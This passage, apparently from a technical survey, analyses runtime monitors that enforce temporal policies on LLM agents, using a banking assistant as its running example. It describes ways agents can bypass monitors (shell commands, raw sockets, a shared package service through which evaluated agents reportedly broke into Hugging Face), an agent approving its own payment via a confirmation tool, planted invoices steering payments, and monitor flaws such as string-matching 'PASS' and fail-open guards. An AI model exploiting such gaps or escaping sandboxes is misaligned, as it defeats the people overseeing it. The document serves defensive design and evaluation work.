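The theory of Aceto and colleagues explains why the two checks differ so much. It distinguishes a system's outputs, which the system starts, from its inputs, which the environment starts. If the agent is the system, and its tools and the customer are the environment, then a tool call is an output and its result is an input. When a monitor suppresses a call, the call never reaches the environment, so nothing happens there. A monitor can also accept a result and keep it from the agent, but for the environment the input has still taken place. For example, when `send_money` reports that it has paid 200 to B, hiding the report does not undo the payment.

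Hiding the result may even make things worse, because a model that never learns that the payment succeeded might send it again. Aceto and colleagues note that blocking an input can leave the system stuck, and they let the monitor supply a default value instead. For an agent, the enforcer should probably replace the result with a message that the tool ran and that the details have been withheld.

Withholding a result does work if the bank wants to prevent the model from reading the text. For example, a rule might forbid the model to see mail from senders outside the customer's contacts. Once `read_inbox` has returned, the application has the mail but the model doesn't, so the enforcer can still remove the planted invoice. One call can therefore produce two events of different classes. When the result of a payment arrives, the enforcer can no longer stop the payment, but it can still suppress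 the delivery of the result to the model.

### Other routes to the same effect

An enforcer in front of `send_money` does not control payments that the agent makes by other means. If the agent starts a program with `run_command`, the enforcer receives one event for that call. The program can then open network connections and call the bank's payment server any number of times without any of these actions going through the enforcer.

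FORGE covers part of this gap. Palumbo and colleagues wrap tool dispatch and also the functions that send requests in `httpx` and `requests`, two Python libraries for web access. A tool that contacts a server through either library therefore still has to pass the monitor. Raw socket writes and direct input and output from the agent's code bypass it. A separate program started from a shell would presumably bypass it too, since the wrappers are in the agent's own Python code.

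The bank can add checks beyond the tool gateway. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows the monitor to have several parts, such as a gateway for tools and a proxy for network traffic, if together they cover every security-relevant action and the agent can't bypass them. The gateway receives a payee and an amount, but the proxy may detect only that some program is trying to connect to some address. In that case, the proxy can block the connection but can't evaluate P1.

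Credentials offer a simpler solution. After approving a web request, FORGE can add a credential to it on the monitor's side. If the payment server rejects requests without this credential, and the agent's programs can't access it, a shell command may reach the server but can't make a payment. The bank no longer has to list every route to a payment, because every payment must now go through the enforcer. The bank still has to check that the shell can't read any file containing an old credential.

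An agent can get around a restriction through a service it is allowed to use. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* traces the failure to a shared service from which the agents could fetch software packages. The sandboxes restricted direct connections, but the agents could still reach the outside because the package service could send requests on their behalf. Agents in separate sandboxes could also communicate by writing data to the service.

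### The two conditions of FORGE's guarantee

Palumbo and colleagues state two conditions under which an action that the policy denies never executes:

- **Complete mediation:** the monitor intercepts every policy-relevant action before its external effect.
- **Faithful observation:** the facts given to the policy correctly describe the events, dependencies, actions and identities that the policy uses.

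The first three questions test complete mediation for one event at a time, but not faithful observation. An enforcer may receive every transfer in time to stop it and still allow the wrong ones because the map recorded an approval that never happened.

Timing can cause the same problem. FORGE delays each verdict until its policy engine has processed everything recorded as leading up to the action. But if a wrapped function starts several tasks at once and these exchange messages that no wrapper records, FORGE can't wait for those messages. The monitor can still stop the action, but it decides without the information that would justify stopping it. Palumbo and colleagues list this as a limitation.

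Both conditions also assume that the agent can't alter the enforcer. FORGE's guarantee doesn't cover policies that allow actions that could compromise it, such as changing the policy itself. So the bank's `run_command` must not have write access to the policy file or the process that reads it.

### Changing the class by redesign

An event's class depends on how the system is designed, so the bank can often change it. Hublet and colleagues give two examples from data protection. A company can make the use of personal data suppressible by having its software request permission from the enforcer before processing each item. It can make deletion causable by giving the enforcer an interface that deletes specific items.

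They work through Article 7(1) of the regulation, which requires a company that relies on consent to be able to demonstrate it. They assume that processing needs prior permission, which makes it suppressible, and that the system only reports consent, purposes and its own ability to demonstrate consent. WhyEnf then confirms that an enforcer can uphold the rule without disturbing compliant behaviour. The study is preliminary, and it assumes the capabilities of a system that they didn't build for the purpose. Its advice on failed checks still seems sensible. It recommends first trying to give the enforcer more control, and changing the policy or the events only if that doesn't work.

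Permission requests are most useful when they are made inside the tool. If the payment server itself sends the request to the enforcer, the request covers the agent, its sub-agents and any program that contacts the server. The bank can set this up for its own payments because it controls the server, but not for a tool it rents.

The bank can also split an action into a reversible part and an irreversible one. For example, the agent can get a tool that writes email drafts, while a separate step sends them. Version control already has this split, since a commit saves changes locally and a push publishes them. Palumbo and colleagues used this split in VS Code Copilot Chat, a coding assistant. The agent could edit files freely, but FORGE blocked `git push` until a static analysis and a scan for secrets had covered every recent edit. The enforcer then only has to guard one action, and the agent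 loses little time.

A delay can make an event suppressible even if the enforcer detects the request late. Suppose the payment server keeps each payment in a queue for ten minutes. The irreversible effect is now the release from the queue, and the enforcer can check it during those ten minutes. The server should release a payment only when the enforcer permits it, because a server that releases everything the enforcer hasn't cancelled will also pay out while the enforcer is down. The transfer event should mark the release rather than the request, because a customer's approval that is 23 hours and 55 minutes old at the request will have expired under P1 by the time the money leaves.

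Delays don't help with disclosures to a person who is waiting for an answer, and they annoy customers who need to pay quickly. A bank might delay only payments to new payees.

Another option is to require a person to confirm an action before it runs. Wang and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but the agent may also know other people named Bob. If the recipient isn't a verified family member, their rule pauses the transfer and asks the user to confirm it. The transfer remains suppressible, but the user decides whether to stop it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that people may approve a prompt without understanding it, so confirmation doesn't guarantee an informed decision.

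### Causing an action or prompting the model

P3 requires the enforcer to order a freeze before the deadline. The event freeze(t) is causable if the bank has a function that freezes a transaction, the enforcer has permission to call it, and the call works without the model. The enforcer also needs its own clock, which a checker implemented only as a hook doesn't have.

Many agent systems offer something weaker under a similar name. In AgentSpec, a rule can respond to a violation by stopping the agent, asking the user, executing a predefined action, or having the model examine itself. The developer chooses a predefined action and its parameters beforehand, and the software executes it. In self-examination, the model is told that it has broken a rule and plans a correction. Wang and colleagues model both as adding an action to the agent's run, but only the predefined action makes an event causable,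 because after self-examination the model may plan a freeze or may apologise to the customer and carry on.

ContrAgent, by Xiao and colleagues, puts more pressure on the model. If a contract requires a certain tool call next, the checker asks the model for that call and rejects every other action it proposes. The model can still end the session without making the call, in which case the checker can only record a failure.

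Their live test on the seven customer-service domains of SOPBench shows that models don't always act on messages about blocked calls. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 40 tasks per domain, ContrAgent raised the share of forbidden tasks correctly blocked from 32% to 98%, while success on permitted tasks hardly changed (90% compared with 91%). In the healthcare domain, however, success fell from 90% to 83%. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the agent, which didn't try again after being told that a call was blocked, although it was free to. In MALADE, by contrast, agents that FORGE had blocked went on to register and repeat their queries. A newer model may respond more reliably than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the typing of P3 assumes a guarantee, which even a high rate of compliance doesn't provide.

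The bank can use both methods. The enforcer can prompt the model soon after the dispute, while the agent is still talking to the customer and can explain the freeze. If the freeze still hasn't happened shortly before the deadline, the enforcer calls the function itself. Only this direct call justifies putting freeze in the set of causable events.

### Classes for the banking assistant

The table applies the four questions to the bank's events and some related actions. It assumes that `send_money` and `run_command` run in the bank's own application, which waits for the enforcer. P1 and P2 keep their typing only if the bank blocks the shell from reaching the payment server. Otherwise, transfer is only observable, and the enforcer cannot uphold either policy.

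| Event or action | What decides the class | Class |
|---|---|---|
| transfer(p, a) | The application asks and waits. A shell command must not be able to pay, for example because only the enforcer holds the credential. | suppressible |
| command(x) | The application asks and waits, but the enforcer can only allow or block the command as a whole. | suppressible |
| actions of a program that a command has started | Nobody asks the enforcer. A network proxy may report or block connections without knowing payees. | only observable, or absent from the trace |
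| known_payee(p) | The account's history already contains the payee. Hiding the result from the model doesn't change this. | only observable |
| approved(p, a) | The customer gives the approval, and the enforcer must not invent one. | only observable |
| dispute(t) | The customer has already complained when the message arrives. | only observable |
| freeze(t) | The enforcer calls the bank's freeze function itself, on its own clock. | causable |
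| delivery of a tool result to the model | The application holds the result and can replace it. The call's effects remain. | suppressible |
| reply to the customer | The application must hold the complete text until the check ends. | suppressible; only observable if the text appears word by word |
| web search on the provider's servers | The bank learns of it afterwards, but can stop offering the tool. | only observable |
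| transfer by a sub-agent | The sub-agent's tools must pass through the same enforcer. | suppressible; otherwise only observable or absent from the trace |

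## Blocked, failed and simultaneous calls in the trace

An enforcer that can stop a transfer also needs a rule for recording the outcome. The model of Hublet and colleagues leaves suppressed events out of the trace and assumes that the system carries out every remaining action. But a real tool call can fail after the enforcer allows it. A payment server may reject the transfer, or the connection may break before the server answers.

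### One transfer from request to record

The table follows a request to pay 200 to A. Besides transfer and paid, it uses two new events, failed and denied.

| Step | What happens | What enters the trace |
|---|---|---|
| proposal | The model requests the payment. | nothing; transfer(A, 200) is only a candidate |
| check | The enforcer evaluates the policies on the trace plus the candidate. | nothing |
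| refusal | The application does not run the tool. | no transfer; denied(A, 200) if a policy needs it |
| release | The application passes the call to the tool. | transfer(A, 200) |
| success | The tool reports the payment. | paid(A, 200) |
| failure | The tool reports that no money moved. | failed(A, 200) |
| no answer | The connection breaks. | nothing, so the transfer stays open |

The check has to include the candidate call, because any trace without a transfer satisfies P1. In ContrAgent, Xiao and colleagues evaluate the proposed call together with its effect on the session's counters, and roll it back from the trace if a contract rejects it. Without the rollback, a refused transfer would leave a violation of P1 in the trace even though no money moved. Five refusals would use up a limit of five transfers per session, and a refused call to a confirmation tool might enable a later payment.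 If the bank wants to react to refusals, for example by ending a session after ten of them, it can write a policy about denied events.

A released transfer that fails can stay in the trace, since P1 allowed it. But a call that enables later actions should do so only once it has succeeded. Agent-C leaves this check to the policy's author. Kamath and colleagues' rule for order lookups, for example, excludes an earlier login with the output "Error: user not found", so the failed login stays in the trace but doesn't permit the lookup.

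The language's `After` operator doesn't offer this protection. It can require, for example, that the agent close a file after opening it, but a failed attempt to close the file satisfies the rule because policies can't refer to future outputs. ContrAgent has a similar problem. One example contract by Xiao and colleagues permits a refund only after a policy check, but its `Call` predicate is true even if the check ended in an error. Testing the result with `OutHas` would avoid this.

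FORGE's policy for the coding assistant checks the scan's result before allowing a push. In one of Palumbo and colleagues' scenarios, the agent writes code with a security hole and tries to push it. FORGE blocks the push, the agent runs the scan, and the scan reports the hole. The push goes through only after the agent has repaired the code and a new scan has passed. A scan from before the edit would not count. But the rule only looks for the string `PASS` in the scan's output, so a report of "11 checks PASS, 1 FAIL" would also satisfy it.

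If a call gets no answer, the safe assumption about whether it succeeded depends on the policy. The bank should treat an unanswered transfer as paid when checking a spending limit, but as unpaid when checking a policy that requires an earlier payment. Retrying the call is risky unless the request carries an identifier that lets the server recognise a repeat.

The enforcer's own actions can also fail. WhyEnf triggers a freeze only at the deadline, so a failed freeze leaves no time to retry. The bank could enforce a 23-hour deadline instead, and record freeze(t) only once the freeze function confirms that the freeze succeeded.

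### What the model gets back

Schneider's monitors end the program at a violation, so the program needs no reply. An agent continues after a blocked call, and its loop requires an output for each call. If that output doesn't show that the call was blocked, the model may tell the customer that the money is on its way.

Ligatti and Reddy's mandatory-result automata fit this situation well, because the monitor must return a result before the program continues. It can pass on the platform's result or supply its own, such as a denial message. It could also supply a false report that the payment went through. This would satisfy P1, since no transfer took place, but mislead the customer, so the policy alone doesn't determine what the reply should contain.

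ContrAgent's reply includes the contract's name, a short explanation and, where possible, the action to take instead. For a refund without a policy check, that action is to call `check_policy` first. A contract can also redirect the call to a safe alternative or pass the decision to a person.

Agent-C first tries to obtain a different call. With an open-weight model, it can read the next-token probabilities and intervene while the model is still writing. It discards an argument of the wrong type, or the whole call if the policy forbids it, and lets the model continue from that point. Closed models don't expose these probabilities, so Agent-C discards the reply and sends the prompt again. If a fixed number of attempts produces no compliant call, Agent-C calls `emit_error`. This tool changes nothing and returns a message with possible reasons for the failure, which the model reads at the next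 step. The trace includes the `emit_error` call, which no policy refers to, but not the rejected attempts.

Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on retail tasks with the small open model Qwen3-8B. Conformance was 100% with both, but the agent completed 42.1% of tasks when Agent-C could go back within a reply and 36.5% when it had to repeat the prompt. Going back within a reply also discarded far fewer tokens (18 per step compared with 257). For closed models, repeating the prompt may achieve little by itself. Kamath and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a sampling temperature of 0, where the same prompt usually gives the same call, so the error message probably accounted for much of the benefit of retrying.

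For a blocked call, FORGE returns a reason and a suggestion, which depends on whether the agent can still comply. The message for a blocked FDA query tells the agent to register and to keep trying if the first registration fails. The message for a blocked leak of secret data tells it not to email external addresses at all. In five attack runs with this policy, Palumbo and colleagues counted six attempts to send the email, so the agent rarely persisted. In the FDA study, the mean cost of a trial rose from $0.059 to $0.071, mainly because of the retries.

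A retry can also repeat the problem that got the first answer blocked. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on OpenClaw, a framework for personal assistants, in a scenario where a manager's agent asks when the user is free. FORGE blocked the first answer because it mentioned doctor's appointments. On the second attempt, the model received only the blocked answer and the reason it was blocked, without the user's private notes. It could remove details but not look up new ones, and it returned only the free and busy times.

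| System | Refused call in the trace | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| ContrAgent | rolled back | the contract, an explanation and sometimes the required call |
| Agent-C | never enters | another attempt, then an error message |
| FORGE | the message that proposed it remains, without a tool result | a reason and a suggestion |

In FORGE, a policy that depends on an earlier action should therefore refer to the action's result, as the FDA policy does.

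### Two calls in one reply

A model can request several tool calls at once. The customer-service rules in τ²-bench forbid this, but FORGE's policies for the benchmark didn't include the rule. When Palumbo and colleagues ran the benchmark with FORGE active, 34.0% of airline turns with tool calls contained more than one call, as did 20.4% of retail turns with tool calls.

Suppose the bank limits transfers to 1,000 euros a day, and the customer has paid nothing yet today. The model requests 600 euros to A and 600 euros to B in the same reply. If the enforcer checks both calls against the same history, it arrives at a total of 600 each time, and 1,200 euros leave the account. It should check them one after the other:

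| Candidate | Total before | Total with candidate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| transfer(A, 600) | 0 | 600 | release, and count 600 at once |
| transfer(B, 600) | 600 | 1,200 | refuse |

The enforcer has to count the first 600 euros when it releases the call, because the second check may come before the first result. If the payment to A then fails, the enforcer subtracts the 600 euros from the total. Alternatively, it can treat the whole reply as one time-point and suppress one of the transfers because they add up to 1,200 euros. In both cases, the order of the calls or an arbitrary choice determines who gets paid. A bank might prefer to refuse both transfers and ask the customer.

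The total must include the candidate call's own amount. Palumbo and colleagues' rule for the coding assistant blocks further edits once more than 1,000 changed lines await a scan. It counts only earlier edits, so a first edit of 5,000 lines passes. This is fine for a reminder to scan, since a separate rule guards the push. But if the same rule were used to limit daily transfers in euros, the first transfer of the day could be of any size.

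Simultaneous calls can also make an enabling event appear too early. Suppose one reply contains `get_transactions` and a payment to B. An enforcer that checks the payment before the lookup returns will refuse it under P2, unless B was already known. But if the application runs both tools first and then records everything at one time-point, P2 holds, because known_payee(B) and the transfer occur together and "once" includes the present. The agent, however, paid B before seeing B in the history.

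Agent-C assumes that the tools' state stays the same between a call's check and its execution. If an application runs calls in parallel, one of the agent's own calls can break this assumption for another by changing the database. For example, two refunds for the same order could both pass because neither had gone through when Agent-C read the order. The application can avoid this by running calls that write to the same record one at a time, with a fresh check before each.

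### Synchronisation and speed

Parallel calls can also break synchronisation, the condition of Hublet and colleagues that events and actions have the same order. If the tools run concurrently, the second call may take effect first even when the calls are released in the right order. In τ²-bench's retail rules, for example, an agent may not change an order's address after modifying its items. If an application runs both changes at once, the trace may show the address change first, as the rules require, even though the database applied it second.

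Their other condition, that the enforcer keeps up with the system, has a precise form:

t > δ_S + 2δ_S↔E + δ_E

Here t is the time available for one exchange between the system and the enforcer. If the enforcer may act before every clock tick, t is the interval between ticks. The system takes at most δ_S for its part, a message takes at most δ_S↔E each way, and the enforcer takes at most δ_E to decide. The message time counts twice because the system sends a report and the enforcer sends back a command.

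Suppose the bank's freeze function takes up to 3 seconds, a message up to 0.1 seconds and a decision up to 0.05 seconds. The right-hand side is then 3 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 3.25 seconds, so a clock that ticks every second is too fast, but one that ticks every minute is slow enough. The inequality uses worst-case times, so FORGE's short median decision time is encouraging but doesn't establish that the inequality holds.

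A slow enforcer does less damage when it only has to block calls, because the calls wait for its decision. Kamath and colleagues allow Agent-C's logic solver up to two minutes per decision, and Agent-C discards a call unless the solver finds it compliant. A slow decision makes the customer wait but doesn't let a noncompliant call run. For P3, the same delay near the deadline could cause a missed freeze.

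ContrAgent is much faster, with a median of about 0.1 milliseconds per call on SOPBench. It keeps the part of the formula still to be satisfied and simplifies it after every event, rather than building a complete automaton for each contract. Xiao and colleagues note that this can delay detecting a violation. Suppose a contract requires the next action after any refund to be a confirmation email, and the next action after a refund above 500 euros to be a report to the supervisor. A refund of 600 euros makes compliance impossible, but the checker may detect this only at the following action, after the refund has gone out.

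### Several agents without a shared order

When several agents work at the same time, FORGE orders their events by the happens-before relation, which Leslie Lamport introduced for distributed systems in 1978. Event A happens before event B if the same participant produced both and A came first, if B's producer had already received A as a message, or if A is a tool call and B is its result. The relation also holds through chains of these steps. If neither event happens before the other, they are concurrent, whatever their timestamps.

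Palumbo and colleagues number the updates to FORGE's event graph, so the policy engine can check that it has processed everything that happened before an action.

Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, builds a temporal logic on the same idea. It extends ZipperGen, a framework in which a developer writes one workflow for several agents. At each branch of the workflow, one agent evaluates a formula over the events it can know about, and the result determines which branch the workflow takes. In the main example, a test runner checks a code change and a committer decides whether to merge it. Part of the committer's condition is

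@TestRunner(status ≠ failed S status = passed)

The operator @TestRunner moves to the test runner's latest event that the committer can know about, either directly or through other agents. The "since" formula then holds if, in the test runner's own history up to that event, the required tests passed and no failure followed. A separate condition requires the result to be for the same version of the code.

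Suppose the tests pass, the committer receives this result, and a further test then fails. If the message about the failure has not yet arrived, the formula holds and the committer merges the change. A log sorted by sending time would list the failure before the merge, so a monitor reading that log would report a violation, even though the committer could not have acted on a message it had not received. Bollig points out that the formula expresses the policy "merge unless a failure is visible". A team that wants all tests to finish before the merge has to make the committer wait for them.

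To evaluate such formulas, each agent keeps a vector clock, a list of how many events of every other agent are in its past, and shares this information in its messages. Bollig proved that an agent's local evaluation always agrees with the logic's definition, and checked the proof in Lean, a program for verifying mathematics.

Suppose one of the bank's customers approves a payment in the chat, then withdraws the approval in a phone call with a different agent. A condition on the payment agent's causal past would still allow the payment if the withdrawal had not reached that agent. Since payments are hard to reverse, the bank should probably send withdrawals of approval directly to the enforcer in front of the payment server.

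Spending limits have the same difficulty. If two agents each request 600 euros at the same time, neither request happens before the other, so a policy that checks only the causal past allows both, even if their total exceeds the limit. The happens-before relation works for policies about influence, such as whether a planted email affected a payment, but enforcing a shared budget requires a central counter that includes every transfer.

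### Compliance and completed tasks

All three systems have run with live agents on simulated customer-service tasks. Agent-C's tests used τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Each cell gives the result without the enforcer, then with it.

| System and benchmark | Model | Compliance | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C, τ-bench retail | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
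| Agent-C, τ-bench retail | GPT-5 | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| Agent-C, τ-bench airline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| Agent-C, τ-bench airline | GPT-5 | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| ContrAgent, SOPBench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32% → 98% | 91% → 90% |
| FORGE, τ²-bench airline | mean of three models | no overall rate | 74.7% → 81.5% |
| FORGE, τ²-bench retail | mean of three models | no overall rate | 86.3% → 87.4% |

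The columns don't measure the same thing for each system. For Agent-C, Kamath and colleagues count a task as completed only if the agent also followed the policies, so some of the gain may come from removing violations. They also wrote 17 tasks per domain in which the user pursues a forbidden goal. On the retail ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what the user wanted in 29.4% of cases without Agent-C and in none with it. The open model Qwen3-32B benefited more on ordinary retail tasks, where its completion rate rose from 25.5% to 53.3%, but its average time per ordinary task across both domains rose from 333 to 480 seconds.

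For ContrAgent, compliance again means the share of forbidden tasks blocked. The 32% comes from an agent whose prompt did not contain the procedure, so the improvement looks larger than it would in most deployments. When Xiao and colleagues put the procedure in the prompt, compliance was 94% without any checker, but the agent completed only 64% of the permitted tasks. A second language model that judged every call reached 98% compliance and 24% completion. ContrAgent's main advantage here is therefore that it blocks few permitted tasks.

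However, completion fell from 93% to 78% on tasks with only one or two constraints, which the averages don't show. In recorded SOPBench runs of the same Gemini model, the same contracts caught only 54.7% of 95 unsafe runs, so the 98% may not carry over to other samples of behaviour. ContrAgent derives from a product of Sponsio Labs, where two of its three authors work, so an independent replication would be useful.

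Palumbo and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview four times on each of 50 airline and 114 retail tasks, always with the written policy in the prompt. The airline gain comes mostly from GPT-5.2, which rose from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini fell slightly from 82.5% to 81.0%. For the 33 combinations of airline task and model in which FORGE blocked at least one call, the completion rate rose from 38.6% to 69.7%, while for the other 117 it was 84.8% with and without FORGE. The agents completed 52 of the 68 airline trials that contained a block. These results suggest that the agents made good use of the denial messages.

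Agent-C's 100% means that every trace obeyed the encoded policy. If the scoring uses the same encoded rules as the checker, the checker almost guarantees that result. The company's written policy may still require more than the encoded one. For example, the encoded refund condition accepts any payment identifier containing `gift_card`. Palumbo and colleagues likewise say that FORGE's guarantee doesn't cover conditions that the policy's author left out. The one-call-at-a-time rule in τ²-bench is one such condition, and agents kept breaking it with FORGE switched on.

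Task scores miss some of these omissions because τ²-bench mainly grades the final state of the database. In 17 retail trials without FORGE, agents looked up products before authenticating the customer, and 13 of those trials still received full marks. Xiao and colleagues applied their contracts to recorded τ²-bench runs and found that 97% to 99% of Claude 3.7's successful runs broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Breaking that rule is fairly harmless. But even with the rule excluded, Claude 3.7 completed only 59%, 26% and 19% of tasks in the three domains on all four attempts without a violation.

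## Approvals and other facts that arrive as conversation

The bank's map still has no line for approved(p, a) or dispute(t), which come from the customer rather than a tool. The map has to turn what the customer writes or clicks into an event with exact values. If the values are wrong, P1 allows transfers that the customer didn't approve.

### What "yes, go ahead" leaves out

Suppose the agent tells the customer that it could pay 200 euros to a supplier and 350 euros to a plumber, and the customer replies "yes, go ahead". P1 needs a payee and an amount, and the reply contains neither. The reply could refer to both payments or only to the last one. The message supplies only the event's time.

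The agent's proposal contains the missing values, but the model wrote that text. The proposal may mention "the supplier" while the later tool call contains an attacker's IBAN. If the map takes the payee from the call, it records an approval for an account the customer never saw. The bank's application should therefore write the proposal itself, using the arguments of the agent's pending tool call.

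The application can also number its proposals and record proposed(n, p, a) when it displays one and confirmed(n) when the customer accepts it. A let binding then supplies the event that P1 needs:

let approved(p, a) = ∃n. confirmed(n) ∧ ♦[0,1h] proposed(n, p, a) in …

The one-hour limit prevents a late "yes" from reviving an old proposal.

Customers also change their minds. Under P1, an approval lasts for 24 hours even if the customer writes "stop" a minute later. The "since" operator can take withdrawals into account:

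□ ∀p,a. transfer(p, a) → (¬revoked(p, a) S[0,24h] approved(p, a))

This allows a transfer only if the customer approved it in the last 24 hours and has not withdrawn the approval since.

### A dedicated approval step

The most reliable source of approvals is a step outside the conversation, because nobody has to interpret the customer's words. The application pauses the call, displays the payee and amount, and records approved(A, 200) when the customer presses a button. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey, found approval steps of some kind in 5 academic papers, 15 production systems and 4 plugins. Some, including LangChain's `interrupt()` function and ChatGPT Actions, tie the approval to the tool rather than the literal command. The map can still copy the payee and amount from the paused call, but this is justified only if the customer saw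 them.

An approval can include more information than P1 needs. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a proposal for combining security controls for agents, gives an example payment permit that includes the user's identity, a hash of the action, an expiry time and a single-use flag. A separate record restricts the amount to between 1 and 20,000 cents. *Agenra* (2026), an authorisation language, also uses up an approval before the tool runs, so one approval can't cover two payments. If the payment then fails, the customer presumably has to approve it again. Agenra's monitor checks that an approval exists, but not whether the person who gave it judged correctly.

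The bank also has to make sure that each approval event comes from a person. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that waits for somebody's approval before running sensitive tools, but its operator can configure automatic approval. If the map recorded automatic approvals as approved(p, a), P1 would hold for payments that no customer had seen. In STAC's chain 395, the agent itself called the confirmation tool and obtained its approval that way.

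In Palumbo and colleagues' OpenClaw deployment, an outside client may receive project data only after a vice president approves. The approval arrives as the result of a dedicated tool, so the agent can't satisfy the rule just by saying that it has approval. However, the rule checks for the string `approved` in that result, so the tool must never report a refusal as "not approved". The predicate also has no arguments, which means one approval could cover later answers about other projects.

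### FORGE's airline rules

A button for every relevant fact would make a conversation tedious, and some facts come up before anyone knows that they matter. In the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a customer may cancel a reservation if it is in business class, if they booked it within the last 24 hours, if the airline cancelled the flight, or if they have travel insurance and a covered reason, such as illness or bad weather. The reservation record doesn't contain the customer's reason, so FORGE's airline policy includes predicates that parse the customer's messages for it. Other predicates test whether the customer asked for checked bags or compensation.

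One simulated customer booked by accident and later calls it a change of plans. Another wants to cancel because of a social event and keeps asking for an exception. Insurance covers neither reason, and asking repeatedly doesn't change that, but either reservation could still qualify for cancellation through its cabin class or booking time. A misread reason therefore matters only for customers who rely on insurance. In 600 airline trials, FORGE blocked 42 tool calls over cancellation eligibility and 22 that added bags the customer hadn't requested.

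The parser can establish that a customer claimed to be ill, but not that the claim is true. *PolicyGuide* (2026), a system that guides agents through company procedures, lets users establish their own choices, preferences and consent by stating them, but requires a tool result to establish a factual condition such as eligibility. By this standard, a customer's message can support approved(p, a), but it can't establish that somebody is a known payee. A dispute needs both kinds of evidence, because the customer decides whether to contest "Tuesday's charge" but the bank has to look up which transaction that is.

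FORGE's airline policy also requires confirmation before any change to a reservation, but the confirmation may be anywhere in the customer's earlier messages and need not concern the same reservation. A "yes" to one booking therefore also permits the cancellation of another. The stricter retail policy accepts an earlier confirmation only if the agent's proposal matched the arguments of the call and concerned the same order. Palumbo and colleagues report that missing confirmation accounted for 27 blocked calls in the retail tasks and none in the airline tasks. The agents and tasks differ between the domains, but a rule that almost any "yes" satisfies would probably block few calls.

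Accepting only the latest message isn't a good remedy either. Palumbo and colleagues had a language model translate the written airline policy into Datalog five times, and tested each version on 15 simulated conversations. Seven of the eight failures were on one task, where the translated rules blocked a legitimate cancellation. They required either a confirmation in the customer's most recent message or a covered reason for every cancellation. No predicate, including the one in the handwritten policy, recognised how this customer phrased the reason. The handwritten policy still allowed the cancellation because a covered reason is only one of several ways to qualify under it.

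During construction, the translated policies had agreed with a model's judgement on every recorded decision. But the recorded run contained only three attempted cancellations, and the model judged all three to be violations, so a rule that blocked every cancellation would have agreed just as well.

The sender of a message also matters. Palumbo and colleagues warn that simulators, wrappers and other agents may all produce messages with the same role label. If the bank's map treats every message labelled "user" as the customer's, another agent could approve a payment.

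### A model as the reader

Customers can agree in more ways than a list of patterns can cover, so several systems use a language model to find the approval. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a model reads the whole conversation before each call that would change something and checks whether the agent has met each item on a checklist. If the customer's confirmation is missing, PolicyGuard blocks the call and tells the agent what to ask. Calls that only read data skip this check.

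This decision requires the conversation. Two agents may request the same transfer, one after the customer agreed and the other after the customer refused. *PolicyGuard* formalises this by showing that if identical calls require different decisions after different histories, a checker without the history must make some errors. *TACT-Bench* (2026) compares guards with and without access to the dialogue. One runs handwritten rules on the tools' state and earlier lookups, with no model calls. The other also reads the dialogue, which takes one model call per change, and treats a required step as not met if it is absent from the trace. However, the guard that reads the dialogue fails open, meaning that an error in the check lets the call through. For payments, a bank would want such an error to block the call.

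Code and a model can share the decision. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), ordinary code first checks the call's arguments against earlier tool results. A model then answers a fixed set of questions about the conversation, and a Boolean rule combines the answers. For P1, the question could be which numbered proposal, if any, the customer's message accepts. The map would then copy the payee and amount from that proposal, so a wrong answer could select the wrong proposal but couldn't introduce an account that isn't in any proposal.

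### Five policies without approvals

Kekatos and colleagues measured what happens when the trace contains almost no approvals. They wrote one policy for each of their five risk classes, all of the same form:

□ ∀a. destructive(a) → ♦ approved(a)

The other four policies each replace destructive actions with one of the remaining classes. On AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, at least one policy fired on 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%), but also on 36 of 123 benign runs (29.3%, 95% interval 22.0% to 37.8%). On STAC, the policies flagged the final harmful step in 347 of 483 chains (71.8%). STAC has no benign runs for comparison.

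MonPoly, its formally verified version, and an independent monitor called DejaVu all flagged the same number of STAC chains. This makes an error in the monitoring software unlikely, but all three read the same events, so their agreement doesn't show that the abstraction map is correct.

On AgentDojo, the temporal part of these policies did nothing. No run contained an approval, so ♦ approved(a) was always false and the policy reduced to

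□ ∀a. ¬destructive(a)

which forbids the action outright. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have given the same verdicts. The results therefore depended on how often legitimate tasks in each suite involve risky types of action:

| AgentDojo suite | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| workspace | 62.9% | 21.7% |
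| travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

The banking policies catch nearly every attack because they flag almost everything a banking assistant does. Adding a condition on the payee's origin reduced the false alarms, since the traces contained payees.

In 52.4% of the successful attacks, a policy fired before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% one fired at that call. But an early alarm doesn't show that the monitor had detected the attack, because a rule that checks only the type of action may fire on a legitimate part of the user's task. Kekatos and colleagues consider the five policies suitable for selecting runs for human review, but not for blocking calls.

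On R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe, the policies fired on 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Many of the unsafe records involve harmful advice or leaks of private information in text, which a check on action types can't detect.

### The approval census

The map identified approvals only by tool name, so poor extraction could have explained why they were missing. Kekatos and colleagues therefore also searched the users' messages and added 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, whose written policy requires agents to get confirmation before they change anything.

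| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| recorded runs or chains | 6,899 | 483 | 1,980 |
| user messages per run (mean) | 1.00 | 2.61 | 7.08 |
| approval before the harmful or changing call | 0% | 0.6% | 52.5% |

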